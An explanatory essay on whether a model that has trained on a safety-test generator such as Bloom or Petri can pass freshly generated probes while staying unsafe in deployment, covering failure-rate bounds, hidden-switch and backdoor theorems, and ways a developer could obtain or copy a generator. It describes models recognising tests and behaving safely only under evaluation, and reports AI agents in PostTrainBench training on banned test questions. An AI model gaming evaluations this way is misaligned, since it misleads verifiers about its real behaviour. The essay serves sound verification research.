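# Training a model to pass a safety-test generator: what a pass on freshly generated tests can show

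## Generated safety tests and what it means to learn the generator

A generated safety test checks an AI model on new cases produced by a computer program instead of on a fixed list of questions. Suppose a verifier, the party that tests the model, wants to know whether the model ever sabotages software it is supposed to maintain. The verifier uses the program to generate 1,000 cases that nobody has seen before, and the model behaves safely on all of them. The verifier then learns that the company behind the model already had a copy of the program and could have trained the model on any number of its cases. How much evidence of safety the 1,000 passes provide now depends on what any such training did to the model.

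A *probe* is a single test of whether a model behaves safely, and a *generator* is a program or AI model that produces new probes on demand. The *probe distribution* is the range of probes a generator can produce and how likely each one is. The *deployment distribution* is the range of inputs the model receives in real use and how likely each one is. A model's *failure rate* is the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which it behaves unsafely, so its failure rates on probes and in deployment can differ widely. The *tested developer* is the party whose model is being tested and who may want it to pass.

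Testers turned to generators partly because fixed tests become less useful over time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it built its own generator, Bloom, partly because fixed tests can end up in the training data of later models, and because models can become too capable for the tests to be informative. Generating new probes on every run addresses the first problem fairly well when everyone acts in good faith.

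The problem gets harder when the two sides distrust each other. Suppose two rival states agree that neither will deploy a model that carries out cyberattacks on request, and an agency of one state tests a model from a laboratory in the other. The agency can send inputs and read outputs, but it can't see the training data, so it can't rule out that the laboratory trained the model for the test. The laboratory worries that the agency will hand-pick unfair probes to make the model fail, so it will ask to see how the agency makes them. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) considers a similar setting, in which a verifier with few resources evaluates a model whose owner it doesn't trust. In one of the paper's schemes, both sides use the same public generator and fix the model and the scoring rule before something like a lottery result determines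 the probes, so neither side can pick convenient ones. Making the generator public reassures the laboratory, but it also gives the laboratory access to the generator, possibly months before it has to hand over a finished model.

### Two kinds of generator

The simpler kind of generator is procedural, which means it is ordinary code that turns a random number into a test input, or probe. Couteau and colleagues write it as a function G that takes a string of R random bits and returns one probe. The same bits always give the same probe, so the generator can produce at most 2^R different probes. Let f(x) be 1 if the model behaves unsafely on input x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate on the probe distribution is the average of f(G(r)) over all 2^R strings r.

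Game levels are the standard example. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) built 16 small video games whose code sets the layout of each level and where and when things appear in it. Their game-playing agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on unseen levels as on familiar ones. Code like this takes little compute to run and is easy for both sides to inspect, but it varies only what its programmer thought to vary. That is a drawback when testing how a chatbot treats a person in distress.

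For that, testers use a model-based generator, in which a language model writes the scenarios from a description. Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, is a good one to look at closely. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe how it works. The tester starts with a configuration file, called the seed, which holds a description of one behavior (resisting shutdown, say), example transcripts if there are any, and choices such as which models do the work. Four stages follow:

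1. Understanding. An AI agent reads the description and the examples and writes a detailed account of what the behavior is, how it comes about and why it matters.
2. Ideation. The agent writes scenarios meant to bring the behavior out. Each one specifies a situation, a simulated user, the standing instructions for the tested model, the environment, and an example of how the behavior might show.
3. Rollout. An agent plays each scenario out with the tested model. It acts as the user and also invents the replies of any software tools the model calls, and it stops when the behavior appears or the turns run out.
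4. Judgment. Another model reads each transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior was present. A further model then writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, which estimates the failure rate on Bloom's probe distribution.

A diversity setting controls how different the scenarios are from each other. With 50 tests and a diversity of 0.2, the ideation stage writes ten separate scenarios and four variations of each. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a newer version of the tool, has the tester specify this explicitly. Five scenarios with two named variations each give 15 tests, including the originals, and a variation can be as small as a change in the user's name. A verifier who is told there are "50 new probes" should therefore find out whether they come from 50 separate scenarios or ten.

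The generator is the code, the seed and the chosen models taken together. When Gupta and colleagues swapped the model that writes the scenarios in a test on political questions, GPT-5 wrote largely neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model did. Swapping the model that plays the user also changed the results. One deliberately odd model, which grew peppier as a conversation went on, scored only about one point above the normal model when GPT-5 played the user, but roughly six points above it when the other models did. Because the conversation adapts to the replies, two models tested from the same seed don't face quite the same probes.

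Bloom detects the behaviors it tests for, at least in models that nobody has prepared for it. For each of ten odd behaviors, Gupta and colleagues compared a model instructed to show the behavior with the same model without the instruction. Bloom told the two apart in nine cases, and in the tenth the normal model showed the behavior about as often as the instructed one. This is decent evidence that Bloom works, but little evidence of how well it would work on a model whose developer trained it to get past Bloom, because such training is very different from adding an instruction.

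Anthropic's other tool, Petri, is for exploring. The tester supplies short instructions for a scenario (Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with over 170), and an auditor model improvises a conversation from them. When the tested model resists, the auditor backs up and tries again. A judge scores the result on dozens of behaviors. Bloom takes a single behavior, writes many scenarios around it and counts how often the behavior occurs.

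Anyone can install Bloom and Petri for free. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) used Bloom's first two stages to help write a public benchmark of 904 scenarios. According to Anthropic, Petri is a major part of how the UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models would sabotage AI research. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic passed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026. Anthropic said it wanted people across the industry to see the results as neutral. The handover is sensible, but a developer who expects a Petri test can still run the same generator privately.

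### Memorizing probes and learning the generator

An unsafe model can pass a generated test in two ways. *Item memorization* is passing because training included the test's exact probes. *Learning the generator* is passing any probe the generator can produce, including new ones, without being safe on other inputs. The first is like a learner driver who has memorized the one route the examiner always takes. The second is like a learner who has practiced every street around the test center but has never driven on a motorway. A new route around the test center would expose the first driver but not the second.

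Fresh random draws work in the same way. If the developer trained the model on 100,000 old probes and the generator can produce billions, a new draw will almost never match an old one, so stored answers are useless. Couteau and colleagues say this holds when the verifier collects the probes after training has ended and nobody changes the model afterwards. The developer then doesn't know the items in advance, and independent draws are enough to stop the model from overfitting to them (doing well on particular examples without learning anything more general).

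But none of those conditions concerns what the model trained on before. The 100,000 old probes and the 1,000 new ones come from the same distribution, and machine learning is good at handling new samples from the training distribution. The test still gives a valid estimate of the failure rate on the probe distribution, but that is the distribution the developer worked on. Couteau and colleagues are clear that their certificate covers only the generator's distribution, unless someone shows separately that real inputs are distributed in nearly the same way. Keeping the random numbers secret doesn't help, because it only hides which probes will come up, and the model can still learn what probes are like in general.

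Even to rule out memorization, the tester has to generate new scenarios. Bloom can also run with fixed prompts, for testers who need exact comparisons between models, and Meridian Labs suggests leaving finished scenarios in place for long-term reproducibility. A tester who reuses those files on a model whose developer has seen them is giving a fixed test, which the model could have memorized.

### Three results of training on a generator

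Training on a generator can leave the developer with three quite different models.

The model may become safe in general. For example, training on thousands of scenarios about not sabotaging a flight-booking system might teach it not to sabotage anything. The verifier would then have little reason to object, regardless of who had access to the generator.

The model may also accidentally become safe only on such probes. Scenarios from one generator often share features unrelated to safety, such as a style of instructions or simulated tools with slightly odd replies. Nothing in the training separates those features from the ones that matter, so the good behavior can become tied to them, possibly without the developer knowing. Gupta and colleagues raise a related worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They found high rates of it in newer Claude models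 and think it could get worse if Bloom's scenarios become part of future training data.

Or the developer may have deliberately made the model safe only on such probes. This is a different problem for the verifier than an accidental gap, even if the two models behave alike. An honest developer will want to hear about an accidental gap and will probably help close it, while a dishonest one will start preparing for the next test.

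*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a toy example of all three. An agent has to cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping in lava. The test uses 1,000 generated layouts, all with visible guardrails around the bridge. In deployment the lava is just as deadly, but the guardrails are there only half the time. One agent avoids lava whether or not it sees guardrails. Another steers by the guardrails and fails without them, which is the accidental case. The third takes the safe path where guardrails are dense and otherwise takes a shortcut past the lava to save steps.

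Santos-Grueiro ran 100,000 episodes per agent in each setting. In the test, the agent that always avoids lava failed 0.009% of the time and the shortcut-taker 0.008%, a difference that is just noise. In deployment, the safe agent failed 0.024% of the time, while the shortcut-taker ended up in the lava 48.381% of the time. At the test rates, the safe agent would pass 1,000 random draws without a failure about 91% of the time, and the shortcut-taker about 92%.

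If two models behave identically on every probe a generator can produce, their test results have the same distribution, and no rule that uses only those results can tell the models apart. Suppose a verifier starts with odds of 60 to 30 to 10 that a model is generally safe, has an accidental gap in its safety, or has a deliberate one. All three kinds of model would pass with near certainty, so the odds after a pass are still 60 to 30 to 10, and they would be the same after a million more probes from the same generator. The pass is useful, though, because it makes it unlikely that the training failed altogether and left the model misbehaving often on the probes themselves.

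However, Santos-Grueiro assumes that some models behave alike on the test but differently from each other outside it, and wrote the rules for the grid-world agents by hand. This shows that a pass can't rule out such a model, but not that training tends to produce one. A real model trained to look safe on probes might still slip up on them occasionally.

The conditions for a gap seem to exist outside toy worlds. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied tests of whether a coding model cheats on its task, and measured how easy it is to tell Petri's transcripts of these tests from real use. On their measure, where higher means more realistic, the tests averaged 4.6%, and giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and codebases raised that to 32.8%. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly, which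 suggests the models in that study weren't acting much on the difference. Training on the generator could change that, because it would pair the features that distinguish tests from real use with good behavior thousands of times.

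## Working out what a pass on generated tests proves

A clean pass puts an upper limit on the model's failure rate on the probe distribution. If that rate is p and the verifier draws n probes independently, the model passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. With 1,000 probes, a model that fails 1% of the time passes about once in 23,000 tries, while a model that fails 0.1% of the time passes 37% of the time.

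To get the limit, the verifier finds the failure rate at which a clean pass would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So 1,000 passes with no failures put the failure rate on probes below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Drug safety researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects not seen in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that seeing no cases doesn't prove a drug is free of the side effect. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives targets of 29 clean trials for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

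The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above 0.3% would pass less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this model's failure rate is below 0.3%. A developer who can keep resubmitting gets another chance to pass on every attempt. If the true rate is 0.3% and the verifier draws 1,000 new probes each time, the model is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 attempts. The verifier therefore has to count the failed attempts too.

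The rule also requires independent probes, but generated probes often come in families, like Bloom's variations on a single scenario. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction that divides n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Here k is the number of probes in a family, and ρ measures how strongly results within a family are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If 1,000 probes come in families of five and ρ is 0.5, they count as about 333 independent probes, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.9%. The correction is approximate, but leaving it out makes the model look better than the results justify.

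The number of probes needed depends on the failure rate the verifier wants to rule out. Kaur considers a regulator who initially thinks a model is equally likely to have an unacceptable failure rate or half that rate, and who thinks approving an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs a pass to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 probes without a failure if the unacceptable rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight fixed test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, too few for the two lower rates, so a generator has an advantage there.

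### From probes to deployment

As Kaur points out, a test with no failures does not by itself limit the failure rate in deployment, so the verifier has to relate the test distribution to the deployment distribution. One way is to ask how far apart they are.

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Let Q be the probe distribution, P the deployment distribution, and F the set of inputs on which the model fails. The model's failure rate is then Q(F) on probes and P(F) in deployment. Since F is just one set of inputs, P(F) and Q(F) can't differ by more than the largest difference for any set:

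P(F) ≤ Q(F) + TV(P, Q)

After 1,000 clean probes, the deployment failure rate is at most 0.3% plus the total variation distance, with 95% confidence. If the distance is 0.2, the limit is 20.3%, and a million more probes would lower it only to 20.0%. Research on how classifiers perform on new kinds of data uses bounds of this form. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents one with an additional term for cases where the correct answers also differ between the two settings. That term is zero here if the verifier counts the same behavior as unsafe in both.

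A model can reach this limit. The difference between P and Q is largest on the set of inputs that are more likely in deployment than in the test, so a model that fails on exactly those inputs has a gap equal to the full distance. If the distributions overlap, though, such a model would also fail some probes, and the verifier could catch it. To be certain of passing, it would have to fail only on inputs that the generator never produces. For example, if 40% of real inputs come with long email threads and no probe does, a model could pass every probe and fail 40% of the time in use.

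The verifier will rarely know the distance, but a classifier can show that it is large. If the classifier sorts an even mix of probes and real inputs with accuracy a, the distance is at least 2a − 1, so 97.5% accuracy means a distance of at least 0.95. Low accuracy doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better classifier may exist, and the tested model could contain it.

Some evidence suggests that the distance matters for existing tests. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Text similarity isn't total variation distance, so this number can't go into the formula. The queries also came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't measure how close the test prompts are to what real attackers send.

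Another way to make the link is to limit how much more likely any input can be in deployment than in the test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when a developer has tested enough that new kinds of failure are unlikely. When the test inputs don't come from the deployment distribution, the method requires the ratio between the two distributions to be known and to have a ceiling. Such a ceiling also limits the failure rate. If no input is more than B times as likely in deployment as in the test, the deployment failure rate is at most B times the test failure rate.

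Mixing inputs from the deployment distribution into the test is one way to guarantee a ceiling, as Li and colleagues mention. If one test input in ten is real, B is 10, and 1,000 clean results show that the deployment failure rate is at most 3%. However, the 100 real inputs would give the same 3% limit by themselves, from the 3/n rule, so the 900 generated probes add nothing to that guarantee.

### How well a model has to recognize probes

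Suppose an unsafe model never fails on inputs it classifies as probes, and fails 10% of the time on all others. If it never mistakes a real input for a probe, its failure rate in deployment is 10%. Its failure rate on probes is 10% times the share of probes it doesn't recognize. The table shows how its chance of passing depends on that share.

| Probes recognized | Failure rate on probes | Chance of passing 1,000 probes | Probes needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
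|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 0.7% | about 600 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.001% | 99% | about 300,000 |

The verifier almost always catches a model that recognizes 95% of probes, because the 50 or so probes it misses produce about five failures. To pass reliably, the model has to miss fewer than one probe in 1,000. Even without special training, some models notice that they are in a test, but this example suggests that noticing most of the time isn't enough to hide a common failure. Training on the generator is worrying because it could teach a model to recognize the last few percent of probes.

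Rare failures are easier to hide. If the model misbehaves on only 0.1% of the probes it doesn't recognize as tests, recognizing 95% of probes gives it a 95% chance of passing 1,000 of them. Even if it recognized none, it would have a 37% chance of passing.

The example also fits the total variation bound. The model classifies 95% of probes, and no real inputs, as probes, so the distance between the two distributions must be at least 0.95. Its failure rates differ by only 9.5 percentage points because it misbehaves just a tenth of the time when it doesn't detect a probe. If it always misbehaved then, the gap would be 95 points. If the two distributions were identical, training could not teach the model to recognize probes from the input alone.

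### Srivastava's limits on black-box testing

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves more general limits for a verifier who can only send inputs and read outputs. The unsafe model in these theorems has a hidden switch that certain inputs turn on. With the switch off it answers exactly as a safe model would, and with the switch on it misbehaves. Nobody has to have put the switch there on purpose. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests included hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. Four quantities describe the situation:

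- m is the number of probes.
- ε is the share of probes that turn the switch on.
- δ is the share of deployment inputs that turn it on, which is larger than ε.
- L is how much more harm the model does on average with the switch on than off, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it always fails with the switch on and never with it off, L is 1.

In the table's first row, the switch is on whenever the model doesn't judge an input to be a probe, so ε is 0.05, δ is 1 and L is 0.1.

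Suppose the verifier draws m probes at random and uses the results to estimate the harm in deployment. Srivastava proves that whatever method the verifier uses, the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

for either the unsafe model or its safe twin. The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that no probe turns the switch on. When that happens, both models behave identically in the test, so the verifier has no basis for giving them different estimates, although their true levels of harm differ by δL. Any single estimate is wrong by at least δL/2 on average across the two. Srivastava's proof uses a slightly wasteful step that gives half of this, which is where the 4 comes from.

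Suppose half of real inputs turn the switch on (δ = 0.5), the model always fails when it is on (L = 1), and one probe in 10,000 turns it on (ε = 0.0001). After 1,000 probes, the error is at least 0.125 × 0.905, or about 11 percentage points. The bound falls to 4.6 points after 10,000 probes and to 0.6 points after 30,000.

If the verifier only wants to see the switch come on once, this takes 1/ε probes on average. To keep the chance of missing it below η, ln(1/η)/ε probes are enough, which is about 30,000 for ε = 0.0001 and a 95% chance of detection. Srivastava states that the verifier requires this many. The proof shows only that they are sufficient, but Kaur's exact calculation gives 29,956, so the difference hardly matters. For 95% detection, the formula is the 3/n rule solved for n. It holds only if every probe that turns the switch on produces a visible failure. If only one in ten does,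 the verifier needs 300,000 probes, as in the last row of the table.

### Why a verifier who can adapt does better

An adaptive verifier can send any input as a probe and chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers, a bit like Petri's auditor. For this verifier, Srivastava's lower bound on the error is (εL/4)(1 − mε). With the same numbers and 1,000 probes, that is about 0.002 percentage points, 5,000 times smaller than the bound for random draws.

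This is because a switch has to be very well hidden to survive an intelligent search. If the inputs that turn it on have something in common, such as a topic or a format, the verifier may guess it and test for it. Srivastava's proof therefore scatters them at random over all possible inputs, so that any input the verifier picks has the same chance ε of being one. Adapting to earlier results then doesn't help the verifier, who finds the switch with probability at most mε after trying m inputs. But the scattering also means that real inputs in deployment turn the switch on with an average probability of only ε, so the harm that the verifier might overlook is tiny, and δ drops out of the bound.

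A large gap can survive an adaptive search only if real inputs share something that the verifier can't find or make. Srivastava shows that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, every deployment input can turn the switch on while no feasible amount of black-box testing reveals it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) has a related result for backdoors that someone plants during training.

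This cryptographic case requires a party who holds a secret and controls the inputs the model receives in use. A model that has only learned a generator's style has no such secret. The cues it relies on might be subtle, but these theorems don't rule out an adaptive verifier finding them.

### What a critic could reject

Srivastava's theorems are about the worst case, and Srivastava agrees that they don't show that typical trained models are like this. A verifier who considers such models very unlikely before the test can reasonably still consider them unlikely afterwards. That starting assumption is harder to justify when the developer has access to the generator and a motive to produce such a model.

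The assumption that the unsafe model behaves *exactly* like a safe one when its switch is off is also strong. The unsafe model may be a little more evasive or a little worse at its job, even on probes it recognizes. The verifier could look for such differences, but it would be hard to know which ones matter without an otherwise identical safe model for comparison.

Srivastava also assumes that the black-box verifier has no access to the deployment distribution. That assumption is often realistic between rival states, but some verifiers could get a random sample of real inputs. About 740 inputs would be enough to estimate the failure rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, provided that nothing else about the session reveals to the model that it is being tested. I think such a sample would be more useful than any number of extra probes, because it removes the gap between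 the test and deployment distributions instead of trying to bound it.

The theorems cover only what a verifier can learn from the model's outputs. A verifier who can inspect the model's internals might see the switch directly.

### When the model has fully learned the generator

The better a model has learned the generator, the smaller ε becomes. A 95% chance of detection requires about 30,000 probes when ε is 0.0001 and about 3 million when it is 0.000001. When ε is zero, no number of probes is enough, because (1 − ε)^m equals 1 for every m. In the example with δ = 0.5 and L = 1, the lower bound on the error then stays at 12.5 percentage points however many probes the verifier runs.

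*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for any test that relies on outputs, however good the judge is. Let d be the average total variation distance between the outputs of a safe and an unsafe system on a test input. After N independent inputs, the probability of flagging the unsafe system can exceed the probability of flagging the safe one by at most N × d. If d is 0.0001, the difference after 1,000 inputs is at most 10 percentage points. If d is zero, there is no difference however many inputs are used. For any d above zero, some finite number of inputs is enough to tell the two systems apart, at least for someone who knows how each one responds.

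The verifier can't tell from a clean pass whether d is tiny or zero. Going from 1,000 probes to a million lowers the 3/n limit from 0.3% to 0.0003%, but the limit still applies only to the failure rate on probes.

Changing the test inputs can help even when adding more of them can't. Santos-Grueiro shows that the total variation distance between a model's behavior in tests and in deployment is at most √(2I), where I is the information that the model's observations carry about which setting it is in. If they carry none, the model can't behave differently in the two settings. But the limit rises quickly with I, and at 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits) it already allows a difference of 14 percentage points.

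## Judging whether the developer could get or copy the generator

To train a model on a generator's probes, a developer needs the generator, a good imitation of it, or a record of old probes. The verifier can rarely find out what the developer did with any of these, but can usually work out which of them the developer could have obtained or made.

### Published generators and leaked settings

Gupta and colleagues released Bloom with the seeds for four benchmarks, which cover sabotage, self-preservation, going along with a user's delusions, and a model's bias toward its own work. They ask everyone who reports a Bloom result to include the seed. This is good practice because other people can rerun the test, but it also lets a developer draw new probes from the verifier's exact distribution.

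Nobody can make a generator secret again once it is public, so the verifier should assume that the developer has trained on it. Replacing the seed at least takes little time. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to devise and generate all four benchmarks.

A verifier who uses public code with a secret seed is better off, as long as the seed doesn't leak. The description of the behavior in the seed file may be close to what the developer would guess anyway, but the example transcripts show what the probes look like. Gupta and colleagues ran Bloom with and without such examples, using a test from the system card (the safety report that comes with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that test, a model picks the best of several items, one of which is labeled as the model's own work. Given four example transcripts, Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order as the system card had.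 Without examples, its scenarios drifted toward a different and looser kind. This suggests that a few leaked transcripts would help a developer much more than the topic alone, though the matching order doesn't show that the two sets of probes are interchangeable.

An experiment with AI agents gives some idea of what a developer could do with leaked test files. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small language model to score higher on a target benchmark. The rules banned training on the test questions. Another AI model then checked the agents' code and data for cheating, and in one round of runs it raised 23 flags against five agents.

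Most often, the agents had loaded the test questions and trained their models on them, which is item memorization. Some did something closer to learning the generator. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the questions its model had failed on a test of calling software functions and wrote training data aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the files of HealthBench, a test of health advice, to find out how often each theme came up and what the graders rewarded, then wrote training examples to match.

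These benchmarks measure ability, not safety. Rank and colleagues also gave every flagged run the untrained model's score, so their results don't show how much the agents gained by studying the test. The experiment does show that an AI agent can do this kind of work in a few hours without anyone suggesting it. The judge caught the agents because it could read their training scripts. An outside verifier usually can't, and searching the training data for copied questions would find nothing if the developer had written new ones in the same style. If a seed may have leaked, it is safest to treat it as published.

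### Probes recorded on the developer's servers

A developer who has neither the generator nor the seed can still collect probes if the verifier sends them to the developer's servers. Something similar happens on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that companies serving their own models to the site can record every question those models receive. These records can help them train for the site, even though its questions come from the public and keep changing. Entering more models brings in more questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that its researchers collected 5.9% of the site's prompts with one model and 19.4% with three.

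They then trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training data that came from the Arena. On 500 hard Arena questions, the version without Arena data beat a fixed comparison model 23.5% of the time, the version with 30% Arena data 42.7%, and the version with 70% Arena data 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the improvement didn't carry over.

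Part of the gain may come from memorizing specific prompts, because people often ask the Arena the same things. For example, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. But repeats at that rate would probably explain only a small part of a 26-point gain. The rest looks like the model learning how to answer a certain kind of question, and a verifier who uses a generator should worry about that kind of learning.

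The 3/n rule also applies to what the developer can learn from the probes. If the verifier sends 1,000 independent probes, any kind of scenario that makes up at least 0.3% of the probe distribution has at least a 95% chance of appearing among them. If the probes are instead 200 scenarios plus four variations of each, the threshold rises to about 1.5%. Every resubmission gives the developer another 1,000 probes to study.

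The verifier can ask the developer to agree by contract not to keep the probes. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) notes that such agreements depend on trust, and that test prompts can also end up in training data by accident. Between two rival states, a promise not to keep logs is worth little if nobody can check it.

### Three ways of running the test

According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), usually either the evaluator takes the risk of handing over the prompts, or the developer takes the risk of handing over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A secured facility that both sides share is meant to avoid both risks.

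| How the test runs | What the developer can record | What stays uncertain | Whom the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier runs the weights | Nothing | Whether the public service behaves like the weights | Its own staff and any cloud provider it uses |
| The verifier queries the developer's servers | Every probe and every reply | Which model answered | The developer |
| Both sides use a secured facility | Nothing, if the protections hold | What any uninspected code does | The chip maker and whoever runs the machines |

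Testers can easily run a model themselves if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, this way in the summer of 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from a public website, ran them on CAISI's own cloud-based servers and never contacted Z.ai's servers. Z.ai therefore had no chance to record the tests, which included private sets of cyberattack and biology requests. CAISI tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through online services, however, so its private tests were less protected from those companies than from Z.ai.

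The drawback is that the verifier has to reproduce the developer's setup. CAISI chose a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users, and it reran two of Z.ai's published benchmarks to check for mistakes. It warned that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards. A company can add filters to its service or run a different model there.

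A model can look worse on private tests than on the ones its developer reports. CAISI (2026) also ran the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. It looked about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which were private. This gap doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained for the public tests, because developers tend to report the benchmarks on which they do well, and the model also did poorly on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI has made public.

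Most leading models are not open-weight, so the verifier usually has to query the developer's servers to test them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods of outside testing protected evaluators' secrets poorly, and called for arrangements that protect both sides. Trask and colleagues have now tried one such arrangement.

Their facility is a secure enclave, a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the company running the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check the fingerprint, then send in the weights and the prompts over encrypted connections. The enclave runs code only after both sides have approved it, releases the results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down. Each side can hide parts of its code from the other, as long as those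 parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

In the pilot, Google DeepMind supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested the model with prompts that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private test. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only GPT-2, a 2019 model, and five rows of data. CAISI has signed a research agreement on such methods with OpenMined, the nonprofit that built the pilot's software.

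The pilot would not yet satisfy two rival states. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that checked the enclave's fingerprint. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting it. The processors came from Intel and NVIDIA, so a Chinese laboratory would have to trust two American chip makers with its weights. The model fitted on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues say that computing cost is no longer the main obstacle, and that legal agreements and code review now take most of the effort.

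Some researchers want to build these guarantees into AI chips. One reason, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), is that secret tests make it harder for a developer to train a model to behave safely only on the test tasks. Secrecy does help with probes the developer could otherwise have recorded, but an enclave can't help if the developer already has the generator or can make a similar one.

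### Secret puzzles that resembled public ones

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a test made of puzzles on colored grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule. The organizers publish some puzzles for practice and keep 120 fully private for the final scoring of their competition. They send another 120 unpublished puzzles to companies' servers, with some risk of a leak.

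Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, concluded that keeping test puzzles secret was no longer enough. When they tested Google's Gemini 3, their software presented each puzzle as rows of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colors. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's color code. Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the model had learned from a lot of ARC data. A model that has trained on many public puzzles can do well on private ones it has never seen if the two sets are too similar, a problem they call "knowledge overfitting". They could not determine whether this had happened by accident or on purpose.

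The color code shows that the model recognized the kind of puzzle, but not that this helped it find the answers. Chollet and colleagues believe it does help, but say they can't precisely quantify how much. Some carryover is also intended, since the public puzzles exist to teach solvers the basic ideas. Recognition alone is a concern for a safety test, because a model that can identify a test from the layout of some numbers may also be able to identify a generator's probes from their layout, even if the verifier has kept every probe secret.

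*Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) shows how much of ARC can be rebuilt from public examples. Hodel wrote a generator for each of the 400 public training puzzles. Each puzzle came with only a handful of examples, from which Hodel "reverse engineered" the wider range they might have come from. Half of the generators are no more than about 40 lines long, and every one can produce at least 10,000 different examples, which takes about ten seconds for a typical puzzle. Hodel wanted to give researchers enough data to study how models learn, and was not trying to beat a secret test.

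The copies were not exact. Hodel deliberately loosened limits such as grid size and the number of objects, and *ARC-GEN* (2025) later presented generators that stay closer to the originals. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) lists a further project, which has human-checked generators for half of the training puzzles. All of these generators produce new examples of known puzzles. A model trained on the copies would still have to work out the rules of the private puzzles, which are different.

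Even so, imitation puzzles seem to be useful. The team that won the 2025 competition relied heavily on synthetic data and scored 24% on the private set, against 17% for the runner-up. It also trained its model further on each puzzle during the test, so the synthetic data may not fully explain its score.

A verifier who publishes sample probes to reassure the developer has the same problem as ARC's organizers. The more representative the samples are, the more useful they are for training.

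### How alike language models write

Sometimes the developer knows only the topic of the test. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, for example, describes its private cyber test as 30 single messages with an openly malicious purpose, and lists the kinds of attack they cover. A developer could give that description to a language model and ask for thousands of similar requests. If the verifier's probes also come from a language model, the two sets might be very similar.

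Some evidence suggests that different models give similar answers to the same open-ended question. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes an experiment in which 25 models each answered the same open-ended questions 50 times. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

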